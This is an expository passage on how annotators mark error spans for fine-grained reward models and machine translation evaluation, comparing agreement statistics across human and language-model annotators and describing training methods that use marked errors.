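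One way to turn spans into labels is to count a segment as faulty if any marked span of the right type overlaps it. For example, this invented answer has three sub-sentences: "Diana Ross released it in 1980, and Amerie covered it in 2003, for a film soundtrack." If one worker marks "Amerie covered it" as irrelevant and another marks "and Amerie covered it in 2003", both make the middle sub-sentence faulty and leave the other two clean. The rule removes boundary noise as long as the spans stay within the same segment. If a third worker's span runs one word further, to "for", the last sub-sentence becomes faulty as well.

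Long spans still produce more faulty labels, but the effect is weaker than it would be word by word. If a span of $\ell$ words falls at random in a text with segments of $s$ words, it touches on average

$$1 + \frac{\ell - 1}{s}$$

segments. With 15-word segments, a 6-word span touches 1.33 of them and a 12-word span 1.73. An annotator who marks twice as much text therefore produces only 30% more faulty segments.

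When annotators label whole segments, the label no longer shows which words are wrong or how many errors there are. In training, a segment earns +1 if the reward model predicts no error and −1 if it predicts one, and this reward goes to the segment's last token. A sub-sentence with one superfluous phrase therefore gets the same penalty as one that is entirely irrelevant.

The choice of segment also affects how much each kind of error counts. Wu and colleagues multiplied the relevance reward by 0.3 for each sub-sentence and the factual reward by 0.5 for each sentence. A sentence with two commas has three sub-sentences, so it can gain or lose 0.9 for relevance but only 0.5 for facts. These weights have a large effect on what the model writes. Lowering the relevance weight from 0.4 to 0.2 increased the average answer from 75 to 110 words.

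They also discarded by hand any irrelevance spans of fewer than five words. In their view, most of these carried little information or came from very strict workers. This settles some of the disagreement by adopting the more lenient workers' standard.

### Allowing for chance

None of the three agreement figures is corrected for chance. The published label counts allow a rough correction, assuming the two workers applied each label at the same rate. For example, 48% of the training sub-sentences had a relevance fault, so two workers labelling at random would agree about half the time.

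| Judgment | Raw agreement | Share with the fault | Approximate kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevance, per sub-sentence | 83% | 48% | 0.66 |
| Factual error, per sentence | 92% | 32% | up to 0.82 |
| Incompleteness, per answer | 85% | 75% | 0.60 |

Workers agreed more often on completeness than on relevance, but after correcting for chance, agreement was lower on completeness. They called three in four answers incomplete, which made chance agreement more likely. The kappa for factual errors is an upper estimate because the 32% excludes sentences whose only fault was irrelevance. If factual errors occurred in 15% of all sentences, kappa would be 0.69.

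These are respectable values, but the workers had unusual help. They saw a human-written answer to each question, and the instructions defined background information as crucial only if that answer used it. Without this reference, workers would have had to decide for themselves what belonged in a good answer, and they would probably have agreed less on relevance.

The instruction not to check facts inside text already marked as irrelevant could also create disagreement. If two workers objected to the same false aside but only one considered it irrelevant, that worker would record only an irrelevance and the other only a factual error. They would then disagree on both questions although they had objected to the same words. Wu and colleagues limited the effect of this by leaving sentences with only an irrelevance mark out of the factual model's training.

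### What the reward models learned

The relevance model matched the workers' labels on 69.6% of sub-sentences, and the factual model matched them on 77.8% of sentences. The completeness model ranked the more complete of two answers higher 70.9% of the time. A conventional reward model, trained on workers' preferences between whole answers, ranked the preferred answer higher only 57.2% of the time. Wu and colleagues see this as support for their view that overall quality is more ambiguous and subjective than a specific fault.

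The four accuracies are not directly comparable, because the tasks differ in difficulty. Going by the training labels, calling every sub-sentence clean would be right 52% of the time, and the relevance model beats this guess by about 17 points. Calling every sentence factually clean would be right 68% of the time, and the factual model beats that by about 10 points. For the two models that compare answers, guessing gives 50%. These two tasks also differ, because people chose the preferred answers directly, whereas an algorithm built the completeness pairs by matching the answers and the workers' corrections to sentences in the source passages. A formula's output may be easier for a reward model to learn than people's overall judgments, even if people agree equally well about both.

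How much of the relevance model's error could come from disagreement among workers? If every sub-sentence had a right label and both workers made random mistakes at the same rate $e$, then 83% agreement means

$$(1-e)^2 + e^2 = 0.83, \qquad e \approx 0.09$$

A perfect model would then match a worker's labels about 91% of the time, well above 69.6%. But the mistakes were probably not random. The researchers read 20 sub-sentences where the model and the workers disagreed, and all 20 contained background information whose relevance was debatable. Two workers might well have disagreed on such sentences too.

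The final test was to train language models against these rewards and compare their answers to 200 questions. Workers preferred the model trained with the three fine-grained rewards in 30.5% of cases and the model trained on whole-answer preferences in 24.5%, with 45% tied. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least as large as this one, 61 wins to 49, would appear more than a quarter of the time. Still, the fine-grained model did no worse, which is notable because only the other model had trained on overall preferences. There is stronger evidence that the fine-grained model did better on specific faults. Workers found fewer errors of both marked types in its answers, and judged them more complete than the other model's in 39 cases and less complete in 19.

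The same group of workers supplied the training marks and the final judgments. If they disliked background detail that other readers would welcome, the model would learn to leave it out, and the workers would judge this an improvement.

The comparison also changes several things at once: the kind of annotation, the number of reward models and the position of the rewards. A smaller experiment in the same paper comes closer to isolating position. It used Perspective, an existing toxicity classifier, to train GPT-2 to write less toxic text. In one version the model received a single reward after the whole text. In the other it received a reward after each sentence, equal to the fall in the toxicity score $T$ since the previous sentence. These rewards add up to

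$$\sum_{j=1}^{L} \big[T(y_1 \ldots y_{j-1}) - T(y_1 \ldots y_j)\big] = T(\text{start}) - T(y)$$

which differs from the single reward, $1 - T(y)$, only by a constant. The total was the same and only its timing changed. Average worst-case toxicity over four attempts was 0.130 with the single reward and 0.081 with sentence rewards, against 0.192 before training. The text also stayed more fluent. The researchers tuned the two versions separately, and the classifier that gave the rewards also measured the result, so this doesn't show that human readers would find the text less toxic. It does suggest that sentence-level rewards can help even without more precise boundaries.

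### Errors that one annotator misses

In the stepwise rewriting described in the previous section, an overlooked fault did little harm because it appeared in both versions of a pair. When workers mark errors, however, an unmarked sentence is treated as free of errors, so if a worker overlooks a false sentence, the reward model learns that it is fine. Only one worker marked each answer in QA-Feedback, apart from the 300 shared answers.

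*Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* (Dou, Forbes and colleagues, 2021) shows how much a single reader can miss. Its annotation scheme, Scarecrow, has ten types of problem, from grammar to self-contradiction. Ten trained crowdworkers read each of about 1,300 paragraphs of news text, most of them written by language models, and marked over 41,000 spans in total. The researchers compared each worker's marks with the combined marks of the other nine, token by token.

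| Type of problem | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 0.88 | 0.35 |
| Off-prompt | 0.88 | 0.31 |
| Needs Google (a claim the reader would have to look up) | 0.78 | 0.20 |
| Incoherent | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| Self-contradiction | 0.51 | 0.09 |
| Grammar and usage | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Encyclopedic (a fact the reader knows to be false) | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| Commonsense | 0.17 | 0.02 |

A worker found about a third of the redundant text that the other nine marked between them, but only 2% of the commonsense errors. Some of this low overlap comes from disagreement about categories. If one worker calls a sentence incoherent and another calls it a commonsense error, their marks don't count as a match. Knowledge matters too, because a reader can mark an encyclopedic error only if she knows the fact. The QA-Feedback workers could see the source passages, which helps explain why they agreed so well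 on factual errors.

Dou and colleagues conclude from their pilot studies that workers have high precision and low recall: they miss many errors, but most of what they mark is a real problem. The table supports this for redundant and off-prompt text. However, high precision is easy to reach when any one of nine other people can confirm a mark. If each of the nine has a 20% chance of marking a given token, at least one of them will do so 87% of the time. For commonsense errors the precision is only 0.17, which is what a 2% chance for each of the nine would produce. These figures can't show whether a mark that nobody else made is a real error or a false alarm.

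Alpha is even less useful for rare errors. Dou and colleagues report an alpha of 0.98 for encyclopedic errors and 0.71 for off-prompt text. Yet of the tokens that at least one worker marked as an encyclopedic error, only 12% were also marked by another worker, compared with 61% for off-prompt text. Even if all ten workers had marked every one of those 12%, an alpha calculated over all tokens together would be at most 0.58 for encyclopedic errors. The researchers instead averaged alpha across paragraphs, so paragraphs in which nobody marked the error may have counted as perfect agreement. They warn that alpha may be deceptively high for rare errors, and recommend combining the marks of several workers.

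The rule for combining workers' marks affects both how many faults are caught and how many clean segments are wrongly flagged. Suppose each of ten workers independently has a 30% chance of noticing a certain fault and a 5% chance of wrongly marking a clean segment. If one mark is enough to flag a segment, the group catches 97% of the faults but also flags 40% of the clean segments. If two marks are required, it catches 85% and flags 9%. Dou and colleagues trained a classifier on the combined marks of all ten workers, and the result resembles the more permissive rule. The classifier found 82% of redundant text, compared with 35% for a single worker, but its precision was 0.23, compared with the worker's 0.88.

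With a single annotator, faults that most people overlook can earn a positive reward. A well-trained reward model estimates how likely an annotator is to mark a segment. If 30% of annotators notice a certain kind of fault, the best estimate for a segment with that fault is 0.3. A rule that gives +1 for every prediction below 0.5 then gives the segment the full reward. A developer could avoid this by basing the reward on the estimate itself, so that a segment with a 30% chance of a mark scores lower than one with a 2% chance. More annotators would also help, but they cost more. Dou and colleagues paid $3.50 for each annotation of a paragraph, or $35 for all ten, whereas an example in QA-Feedback cost about $1.65.

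### Where boundary disagreements come from

Some annotators mark longer spans than others. Javorský, Bojar and Yvon (2025), in *MockConf*, had professional translators divide transcripts of student interpreters' speech into spans and label them as translation, paraphrase, summary and so on. One annotator's spans were nearly twice as long as the others'. The researchers think the annotators differed mainly in what they counted as translation rather than another category. One person might mark a paraphrase as a single span where another divided it into several. But the annotator with the long spans was also the only one who worked on Spanish, so the language or the recordings may account for part of the difference.

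Two of the annotators both worked on one Czech-English recording, which allows a better controlled comparison. Kappa for boundaries was 0.56 in the original speech and 0.57 in the interpretation, while kappa for labels was lower, at 0.41 and 0.25. At most 30% of one annotator's links between a source span and a target span had an exact counterpart in the other's work, and at most 20% did if the labels also had to match. Agreeing on how to divide the text would therefore not have removed the disagreement, because the annotators differed even more about how to label the spans.

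Sometimes two ways of dividing the text into spans are equally defensible. For *MisSpans* (Liu, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), two annotators compared fake news stories with real ones and marked the shortest spans that conveyed misinformation. The real version of one story reports that a football club's fans denounced the signing of a goalkeeper who had served time for murder. The fake version claims that his "multitudes of supporters are happy to see him vindicated at last". One annotator marked all eleven words, because the real story never mentions the player's own supporters. The other marked "multitudes of supporters" and "vindicated" separately, as two distortions. This is label variation in the strict sense, since the researchers accept that either analysis is defensible. They preferred the split version because it shows more precisely how the fake story alters the facts, though the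 choice would make no difference to a sentence-level reward.

On 30 stories from the trial phase, the *MisSpans* annotators reached an F1 of 0.755 with what the paper calls exact matching and 0.854 with relaxed matching, which counts any overlap as agreement. The gap understates the boundary problem because the exact version also gives partial credit. In the paper's example, one annotator marks "cause serious long term" and the other marks "long term side effects". The method splits these into three pieces and counts the shared "long term" as a match, giving an F1 of 0.5 where true exact matching would give 0. In a sample of 30 stories from the final dataset, the exact-match F1 was 0.703 and the relaxed F1 was 0.846, even though the annotators had by then settled their disputes over long and split spans.

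Annotators also often mark a whole phrase when only a small part of it is wrong, according to *Enoki* (2026), a paper on detecting false statements in model output. The extra words matter for token-level rewards, but much less under the overlap rule, provided the phrase stays within one sentence.

Very short spans do not guarantee agreement either. In *Something Just Like TRuST*, Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau (2025) had three students mark the toxic part of social media posts and similar texts. The students marked either individual words or the entire sentence, which left little room for small boundary errors, and the median span was one word. Yet alpha for the spans was only 0.55, almost the same as the 0.56 for whether a text was toxic. Some of the disagreement may lie in the choice between a word and the sentence. The researchers used the MASI distance, and if it compares sets of words,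 one word against a ten-word sentence that contains it gives a distance of 0.93 out of 1. Two students who agreed that a sentence was toxic could therefore count as disagreeing almost completely about which part was toxic. But agreement on toxicity itself was also low, so larger units would not solve the problem here.

The way researchers merge several annotators' spans adds further boundary noise. *Mycelium* (2026) compares one annotator's spans with a reference built from the remaining annotators. Exact-match F1 was 0.288 when the reference kept only characters that a majority had marked, and 0.071 when it kept every character that anyone had marked. Keeping every marked character usually produces a span that runs from the earliest start to the latest end, which may match no annotator's original span. Overlap, measured by intersection over union (the Jaccard index applied to characters),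 fell much less, from 0.561 to 0.462.

Some studies report high agreement on boundaries, but the annotation procedure can inflate it. In *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), a corpus of false statements in Arabic answers, experts and reviewers reached an intersection over union of 0.83. The reviewers were checking the experts' annotations, though, and people often accept an existing span even when they would have drawn a slightly different one themselves. *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) reports a more independent test. Members of a research team marked false passages in a set of English answers that already had official labels, and they averaged 0.43 against those labels (range 0.37 to 0.48). The team did not have the exact reference texts and may have followed different guidelines, so this figure is probably too low. All of the team's automatic systems matched the official labels better than its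 best human annotator did.

These cases are a reason to collect fine spans and train on coarser units. Dou and colleagues asked for the smallest possible span because a researcher can later expand a marked word to its sentence but can't recover the word from a marked sentence. Expanding spans to sentences removes most disputes over long and split spans, extra words and merged boundaries, but it doesn't resolve disagreement about whether anything is wrong or recover missed errors.

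### Span rewards without human spans

In some newer methods, a model produces the spans and people only check them. *Text2Grad* uses a reward model that writes a critique and marks the good and bad passages it refers to. Three annotators per dataset judged whether the spans were correct and whether the critique justified them, on 100 examples each. They approved 94% for programming tasks, 86% for summaries and 82% for open questions. These approval rates are not comparable with the agreement figures above, because an annotator who approves a span might never have marked it herself, and checking existing spans does little to detect errors the model missed. The ranking of the tasks is still plausible, since a bug is easier to verify than a weakness in an essay.

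Replacing human annotators with language models does not remove the disagreement either. Kasner and colleagues found only moderate agreement between language models and skilled human annotators on spans, although the models made errors at about the same rate as skilled crowdworkers.

A model can also learn to locate errors without annotated spans. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes methods that learn a reward for every token from labels on whole responses, and proposes a new one. The new method adds terms to the training loss that push the score after each token towards the expected score of the finished response. A drop in the score then indicates where the response went wrong, though no person has marked it. This avoids boundary noise, but the model depends entirely on people's judgments of whole responses, the kind of label that the QA-Feedback reward model predicted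 least accurately.

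## Marking translation errors, by people and by language models

Annotators who look for translation errors mark different passages, even though many are professional translators who do this work regularly. They disagree despite being able to check every phrase against a source text, which people who judge open-ended answers usually can't do. The disagreement is unusually well documented because the annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) releases human annotations of the competing systems' output, and other researchers have had language models and new groups of people annotate the same translations again.

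### Two marking schemes

The more detailed scheme is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), which came out of two European research projects between 2012 and 2018. As *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) explains, it supplies a standard hierarchy of translation problems that users can shorten or extend. An annotator marks each error, picks a category such as omission or grammar, and calls the error major if it could mislead the reader and minor if it couldn't. She gives no overall score. A formula adds up the errors instead, with a low weight for minor punctuation errors:

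$$\text{MQM} = 5\,n_{\text{major}} + 1\,n_{\text{minor}} + 0.1\,n_{\text{punctuation}}$$

Lower scores are better. Because a major error counts as much as five minor ones, a single disputed mark can decide a comparison. Suppose two annotators both find four minor errors in translation B, for a score of 4. They also both find two minor errors in translation A, but the second annotator marks another phrase in A as a major mistranslation. A scores 2 for the first annotator, who prefers it to B, and 7 for the second, who prefers B. If the second annotator had marked that phrase as minor, A would have scored 3 and still won. So annotators can agree on where every error is and still rank the translations differently because they disagree about severity.

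*Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) proposed a simpler scheme, ESA, in which annotators mark errors and their severity but not their category, and then score the translation themselves from 0 to 100. ESA drops the MQM formula partly because the formula ignores length. Repeating a text and its translation doubles the MQM score, although the quality is the same. The formula can also count one mistake twice. In one of the paper's examples, a system translated "I've entered the burrata dimension" with a German verb for entering data. This made the auxiliary verb wrong too, so the annotator marked two spans. She gave the translation 70, whereas the formula would have penalized it for two errors.

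The number of errors marked depends heavily on who marks them. On the same English-German translations, two groups using ESA marked 0.45 and 1.00 errors per segment (a sentence or short paragraph). A group using MQM marked 0.53, while the original WMT annotators, also using MQM, had marked 3.37. Kocmi and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to differences between the groups of annotators. Yet ESA and the repeated MQM annotation each put 94.9% of the 78 pairs of translation systems in the same order as the original annotation. The order stays mostly the same because a group that marks few errors does so for every system, and other differences average out over hundreds of segments. Averaging helps much less when a developer trains a model on individual spans.

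### How well people and language models agree

Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) made the broadest comparison so far in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*. They used the WMT23 annotations (MQM, two language pairs), the WMT25 annotations (ESA, 14 language pairs) and a private set of MQM annotations covering 70 language pairs. Most segments were long, with about 140 words in a typical English source text. The language models Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B annotated the same translations. Each row of the table gives F1 between two people and F1 between people and the best model for that row.

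| | WMT23, people | WMT23, best model | WMT25, people | WMT25, best model | 70 pairs, people | 70 pairs, best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any overlap | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Characters | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Major errors | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Minor errors | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Segment has no error | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.15 |

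About half of one professional's marks on the WMT23 translations did not overlap with any of the other's, even under the lenient overlap measure. Agreement was lower still when the category also had to match, at 0.37 for mistranslation, 0.36 for omission, 0.19 for awkward style, 0.08 for inconsistency, 0.04 for name formats and 0.00 for register (such as an overly informal pronoun). Some of these scores may be low because annotators marked the same words but chose different categories.

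Almaghout and colleagues suggest that ESA may produce less disagreement about scores because annotators enter the score directly. The F1 figures can't be used to test this, because the WMT23 and WMT25 sets differ in languages, texts and annotators. The same caution applies to severity, where people agreed more about major errors than minor ones in both WMT sets, but more about minor errors in the set of 70 pairs.

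The models did worst on minor errors. On the WMT23 data, people's agreement with one another was 0.33, and no model's agreement with them was above 0.17. This weakness will matter more as translation improves, because two good systems may differ only in minor errors.

At least 80% of the character positions that models gave for their spans also didn't match the words they quoted. The researchers therefore searched the text for the quoted words and used the first place they appeared. This is sensible, but it puts the mark in the wrong place whenever a model flags the second occurrence of a word. Another part of the gap in character overlap may come from the ESA instructions, which require annotators to mark the entire translation if it is in the wrong language or variety. The marks of two people who follow that rule overlap completely, while those of a model that doesn't follow it overlap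 with theirs much less.

About 60% of the translations meant to be in Egyptian Arabic were in Modern Standard Arabic. People and models were both instructed to give these translations a score of zero. People did so, and their scores agreed with an alpha above 0.90. The models gave the same translations high scores, and their alpha with people was negative. The agreement among people was by far the best in the study, but it mostly reflects this one rule, which any Egyptian reader can apply at a glance. Elsewhere, alpha for scores was almost always below the common threshold of 0.667, and it was very low for Maasai.

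For some language pairs, people agreed more with a model than with one another. On MQM scores in the set of 70 language pairs, Gemini agreed with people significantly more than they agreed with each other in 25 pairs and significantly less in 7. The corresponding counts were 25 and 11 for GPT-OSS, 10 and 18 for Qwen, and 3 and 55 for DeepSeek. On ESA scores, counting each language pair separately in each type of text, Gemini's agreement with people was significantly higher than people's agreement with each other in 8 of 44 cases and lower in 20.

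A model can pass this test without being accurate. Suppose each annotator's scores have a correlation of $r_h$ with the true quality and a model's scores have a correlation of $r_m$, with independent errors. Then

$$\text{corr(person, person)} = r_h^2, \qquad \text{corr(person, model)} = r_h\,r_m$$

If $r_h$ is 0.5 and $r_m$ is 0.6, the first figure is 0.25 and the second is 0.30. The model wins, but its scores account for only 36% of the variation in quality. This fits the results, because 20 of Gemini's 25 wins were in pairs without English, where people agreed least. Almaghout and colleagues also warn against treating such wins as proof that models can replace people.

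They do see a use for the models in checking human work. For English-Hindi and English-Thai, the two rounds of human annotation had agreement near or below zero, and Gemini's annotations agreed far better with one round than with the other. The researchers conclude that one round probably has problems and that a model can help identify which. Such a difference seems a good reason for further checks, but the round that agrees with the model isn't necessarily better, since an annotator who had secretly used a language model would produce the same pattern.

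These results all come from one prompt without examples. DeepSeek and Qwen ran with reasoning switched off, GPT-OSS ran with little reasoning, and stronger models were available by 2026, so a developer could probably now get better results. But the WMT23 annotations may have been in the models' training data, which would inflate their scores on that set.

### Correct marks that nobody else made

An F1 score against another annotator's marks is a poor way to judge a model if that annotator makes many mistakes. Kasner and colleagues therefore examined the marks themselves as well as the agreement. They tested six models on three tasks: finding errors in short texts generated from data such as weather forecasts, errors in translations from English, and propaganda techniques in news articles.

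The crowdworkers on the data-to-text task had passed a demanding test. Of 230 candidates, only 50 reached an F1 above 0.5 against the researchers' own marks and qualified. The strongest models agreed with these workers about as well as the workers agreed with each other. OpenAI's o3-mini did best, with an F1 of 0.33 when categories had to match and 0.46 when they didn't. Seven of the researchers, annotating 12 texts themselves, reached only 0.44 with one another. On propaganda, which has 18 categories, the best model's gamma was 0.16, compared with 0.31 among experts. On translation, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an F1 of 0.26 and the other models between 0.16 and 0.17, but too few translations had two human annotations for a reliable human comparison. (Almaghout and colleagues cite this study as finding that people consistently agree better with each other than with models, but the data-to-text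 results don't bear that out.)

The researchers then judged 216 of the models' marks without knowing which model had made them, and accepted 49.5% as fully correct. Using the same procedure, they accepted 45% of 108 marks by crowdworkers. With samples of this size, the difference could easily be due to chance. The comparison also isn't quite even, because half of the models' marks came from the harder propaganda task, while all of the crowdworkers' marks came from the data-to-text task. The sample of model marks gave rare categories as much weight as common ones, so 49.5% does not estimate how often the models' marks were correct overall. The researchers did not check the translation marks because they did not know most of the languages well enough.

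A model can be as accurate as a worker and still disagree with her often, because each may mark different faults in the same text. False alarms lower agreement further. If a worker and a model each mark three of a text's ten real faults at random and add three false alarms of their own, half of each one's marks are correct, but the F1 between their marks averages only 0.15. Two models might also agree very well on marks that are wrong, since Kasner and colleagues found that models often mark harmless rounding as an error.

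The models' marks that the researchers accepted as correct show roughly how people and models disagreed. Human annotators had also marked 51% of the text in them, 24% in the same category as the model and 27% in a different one. They had left the other 49% unmarked. Some of that must come from small differences in where marks began and ended, but much of it looks like faults the annotators missed, because the researchers agreed that the faults were there.

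### Changing how people annotate

If annotators often miss errors, they should agree better when something draws their attention to those errors, as a second translation of the same text can. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had professional translators mark errors in one translation at a time and in two translations side by side. In a third condition, the translators only chose the better of the two. Agreement on which translation was better (alpha) rose from 0.22 to 0.25 for Chinese-English and from 0.23 to 0.36 for English-German when annotators marked errors side by side. It was 0.24 for both language pairs when they chose without marking errors. Marking errors therefore seems to have helped annotators compare translations, at least for English-German, though choosing without marking costs about a third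 less than ordinary MQM.

Annotators were also more consistent when they saw the translations side by side. When the same error appeared in two translations, they marked the same span in both 68% of the time in Chinese-English and 79% of the time in English-German, compared with 27% and 45% when they saw the translations separately. Inconsistent marking can distort comparisons. If an annotator notices a shared error half the time, independently in each translation, then half the time she will penalize only one of them. Side-by-side marking helps even when she is wrong about the error, because a false alarm marked in both translations cancels out in the comparison, though it does not cancel out in training that penalizes the marked words themselves.

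Reviewing existing marks also raises agreement. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, professional translators revised marks on the WMT23 news translations without being told whether the marks were their own, a colleague's or an automatic system's. The ranges in the table cover both language pairs.

| Source of the marks | Kept | Changed | Deleted | Newly added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same person | 81–83% | 6–8% | 10–11% | 30–41% |
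| A colleague | 62–67% | 12–13% | 21–25% | 55–59% |
| An automatic system | 48% | 23–28% | 25–29% | 174–202% |

These figures almost directly measure whether translators endorse each other's marks. Two translators working independently had a character F1 of only 0.31 to 0.35, but when they saw a colleague's marks, they deleted no more than a quarter of them. When they reviewed their own earlier work, they added roughly three or four error marks for every one they removed, so much of the original disagreement must have come from errors they had overlooked.

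To measure how often people let a bad mark stand, the researchers added false major-error marks to one or two random words that no annotator had marked. Raters left 13% of these marks unchanged in Chinese-English and 25% in English-German, and altered another 4–5% without deleting them. Raters varied widely. One kept 79%, while the median rater kept 9% in Chinese-English and 14% in English-German.

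The planted errors make it possible to correct the endorsement rate. Let $v$ be the share of a colleague's marks that a rater would accept on careful thought, and $a$ the share of bad marks that survive anyway. If raters never delete a mark they agree with, the share that survives is

$$s = v + (1-v)\,a, \qquad v = \frac{s-a}{1-a}$$

For Chinese-English, $s$ is 0.75 and $a$ is 0.18, and for English-German they are 0.79 and 0.29. Both pairs give a $v$ of about 0.70. The true value may be lower, because a colleague's mistaken mark is more plausible than a random word with a random category and will survive more often. Still, an estimate near 70% is much higher than an F1 of 0.31 would suggest.

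After both translators had revised a set of marks, F1 between them rose to 0.36–0.39. The researchers compared only annotations that came from separate people at both stages, so copying the same marks can't explain the rise. However, the translators also marked more text after revising, which raises F1 by chance and could explain part of the gain. The extra marking is less likely to explain the better agreement on rankings. Two translators agreed on whether one translation was better than, worse than or equal to another in 53–58% of cases before revision and 57–66% afterwards.

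### Do suggested marks make people more accurate?

Suggestions from a language model are much cheaper than a colleague's marks. Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (*AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, 2024) used GEMBA, a system that prompts GPT-4 to list translation errors. Professional translators corrected its marks and then scored each translation, as in ordinary ESA. Their final annotations had 1.63 marked errors per segment, compared with 0.45 without assistance, and they took slightly less time, 52 seconds per segment instead of 58.

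With suggestions, the correlation between annotators rose from 0.33 to 0.67 for MQM-style scores calculated from the marks, and from 0.38 to 0.53 for scores the annotators assigned directly. When some annotators repeated the work two months later, the correlation with their own earlier scores was 0.49 with suggestions and 0.22 without.

The first of these increases is weak evidence of accuracy, because both annotators began with the same marks. If two people receive the same ten suggestions and each keeps eight at random, their F1 will average 0.80 even if neither reads the translation. Zouhar and colleagues accept that the pre-filled marks explain the agreement on marks, and rely more on the scores, which annotators chose on their own. But those scores aren't independent of the suggestions, since both annotators saw the same highlighted errors. Average scores fell from 81.8 to 76.7, probably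 because the highlights drew attention to faults. GEMBA and the annotators who used it both ranked a GPT-4 system as the best translator, which Zouhar and colleagues regard as a sign of bias towards systems built on the same model.

The researchers tested whether annotators were paying attention by inserting nonsense into translations and leaving it unmarked by GEMBA. Annotators with suggestions marked the nonsense 71% of the time, compared with 56% for those without, which is good evidence that they were still reading the unmarked text. However, their scores were less sensitive to the damage. They scored the intact translation higher than the damaged one in 76% of cases, compared with 86% for annotators without suggestions. Annotators also became more sceptical of suggestions after meeting such a passage, accepting 84% in the document before it and 73% in the document after it.

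*MQM Re-Annotation* includes a better test, which gives each annotator suggestions from a different source and compares the results with marks that no machine has influenced. One translator worked either from scratch or from an automatic system's marks, and the researchers compared the result with a different translator's revision of a human colleague's marks. Starting from automatic marks raised character F1 from 0.33 to 0.38 for Chinese-English and from 0.37 to 0.43 for English-German. When the researchers compared against translators who had revised their own marks, the gain was zero for Chinese-English and 0.02 for English-German. Copying could produce these gains only if the automatic marks resembled those that people make unaided, which would itself be evidence that the automatic marks are good. The suggestions therefore seem to improve accuracy a little, but by much less than one would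 expect from the rise in agreement in Zouhar's study.

Annotators' failure to add missing errors is a bigger worry than their failure to delete false ones. In Zouhar's study, GEMBA found no error in about a quarter of segments, and annotators added none to 88% of these. Zouhar and colleagues infer that GEMBA misses little, and propose skipping such segments to save almost 25% of the budget. But *MQM Re-Annotation* reports that translators working from scratch found 2.7 times as many errors as the automatic systems, one of which was GEMBA. When they revised automatic marks, they added roughly two errors for each one supplied. These translators were more experienced with MQM than Zouhar's annotators, and might well have found errors in many of the segments that Zouhar's annotators left blank. Skipping those segments may do no harm when the aim is to rank translation systems, since the ranking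 hardly changed, but in training data it would label text as error-free when the automatic system had missed its errors.

### Learning from marked errors

In *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues (2024) trained translation models directly on MQM marks with a method they call Training with Annotations. It needs no reward model, and it doesn't treat every word in a marked span as wrong.

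In their example, a system should have written "a blessing in adversity" but wrote "a blessing in disguise", and the annotator marked "disguise". The model handles this word as two tokens, "dis" and "guise". Only "dis" deserves a penalty, because once the model has written it, "guise" is the right way to continue. The method therefore penalizes the probability of the span as a whole. If the tokens have probabilities $p_t$ and the error has the MQM weight $w$ (5, 1 or 0.1), the loss is

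$$L = -w \ln(1-P), \qquad P = \prod_{t \in \text{span}} p_t$$

Calculus shows how the penalty spreads over the tokens. The model computes a raw score for each possible token before converting it to a probability, and training pushes the raw score of token $t$ down in proportion to

$$\frac{w\,P\,(1-p_t)}{1-P}$$

Suppose "dis" has a probability of 0.40 and "guise", after "dis", has 0.98. With a weight of 1, the push is 0.39 on "dis" and 0.01 on "guise". If the loss treated each token separately, as $-\ln(1-p_t)$, the push would equal $p_t$, which is 0.40 for "dis" and 0.98 for "guise". The larger penalty would then fall on "guise", which is not the source of the error.

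This design makes some boundary errors less harmful. A token that follows almost automatically from the one before gets hardly any penalty, even if an annotator includes it by mistake. But marking too long a span also weakens the penalty on the tokens that are actually wrong. If the annotator had included five more tokens, each with a probability of 0.60, $P$ would fall from 0.39 to 0.03, and the push on "dis" would fall to 0.02, about a twentieth of its former strength.

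The model learns to imitate unmarked text before the first error. The method ignores unmarked text after the first error, because that text continues from a mistake that the model should no longer make. An annotator who overlooks an early error therefore teaches the model to repeat it, and a false alarm near the beginning makes the method ignore the unmarked text in the rest of the translation.

The training data consisted of about 28,000 English-German and 31,000 Chinese-English translations from WMT20 and WMT21. For comparison, the researchers also trained the same 602-million-parameter model with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches it to imitate every translation, including the errors, and with DPO. For DPO, they paired every two translations of the same text that had different MQM scores. The table shows results on WMT23 texts by two automatic measures, MetricX (lower is better) and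 COMET (higher is better).

| Training | German, MetricX | German, COMET | Chinese, MetricX | Chinese, COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.20 | 0.429 | 4.94 | 0.066 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.57 | 0.481 | 4.25 | 0.255 |
| DPO | 3.79 | 0.455 | 4.07 | 0.113 |
| Training with Annotations | 2.94 | 0.507 | 4.09 | 0.277 |

Training with Annotations was significantly better than both alternatives for German. For Chinese, it matched DPO on MetricX and scored much higher on COMET. The researchers then added human reference translations to the data and tried a simpler method, fine-tuning only on these and on translations without any marked error. This did nearly as well for German, with a MetricX score of 2.95, compared with 2.88 for Training with Annotations on all the data. For Chinese, there was no clear difference between the two methods on COMET.

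Disagreement between annotators may help explain why DPO did so poorly for German. DPO uses only which translation has the lower score, not where the errors are, and any difference in score was enough to make a pair, even 0.1 for a comma. Since WMT23 translators agreed on the order of two translations little more than half the time, another annotator would probably have given many of these pairs a different order or a tie. A disputed error can reverse a translation's order against all the others in DPO, while in Training with Annotations it affects only the translation that contains it.

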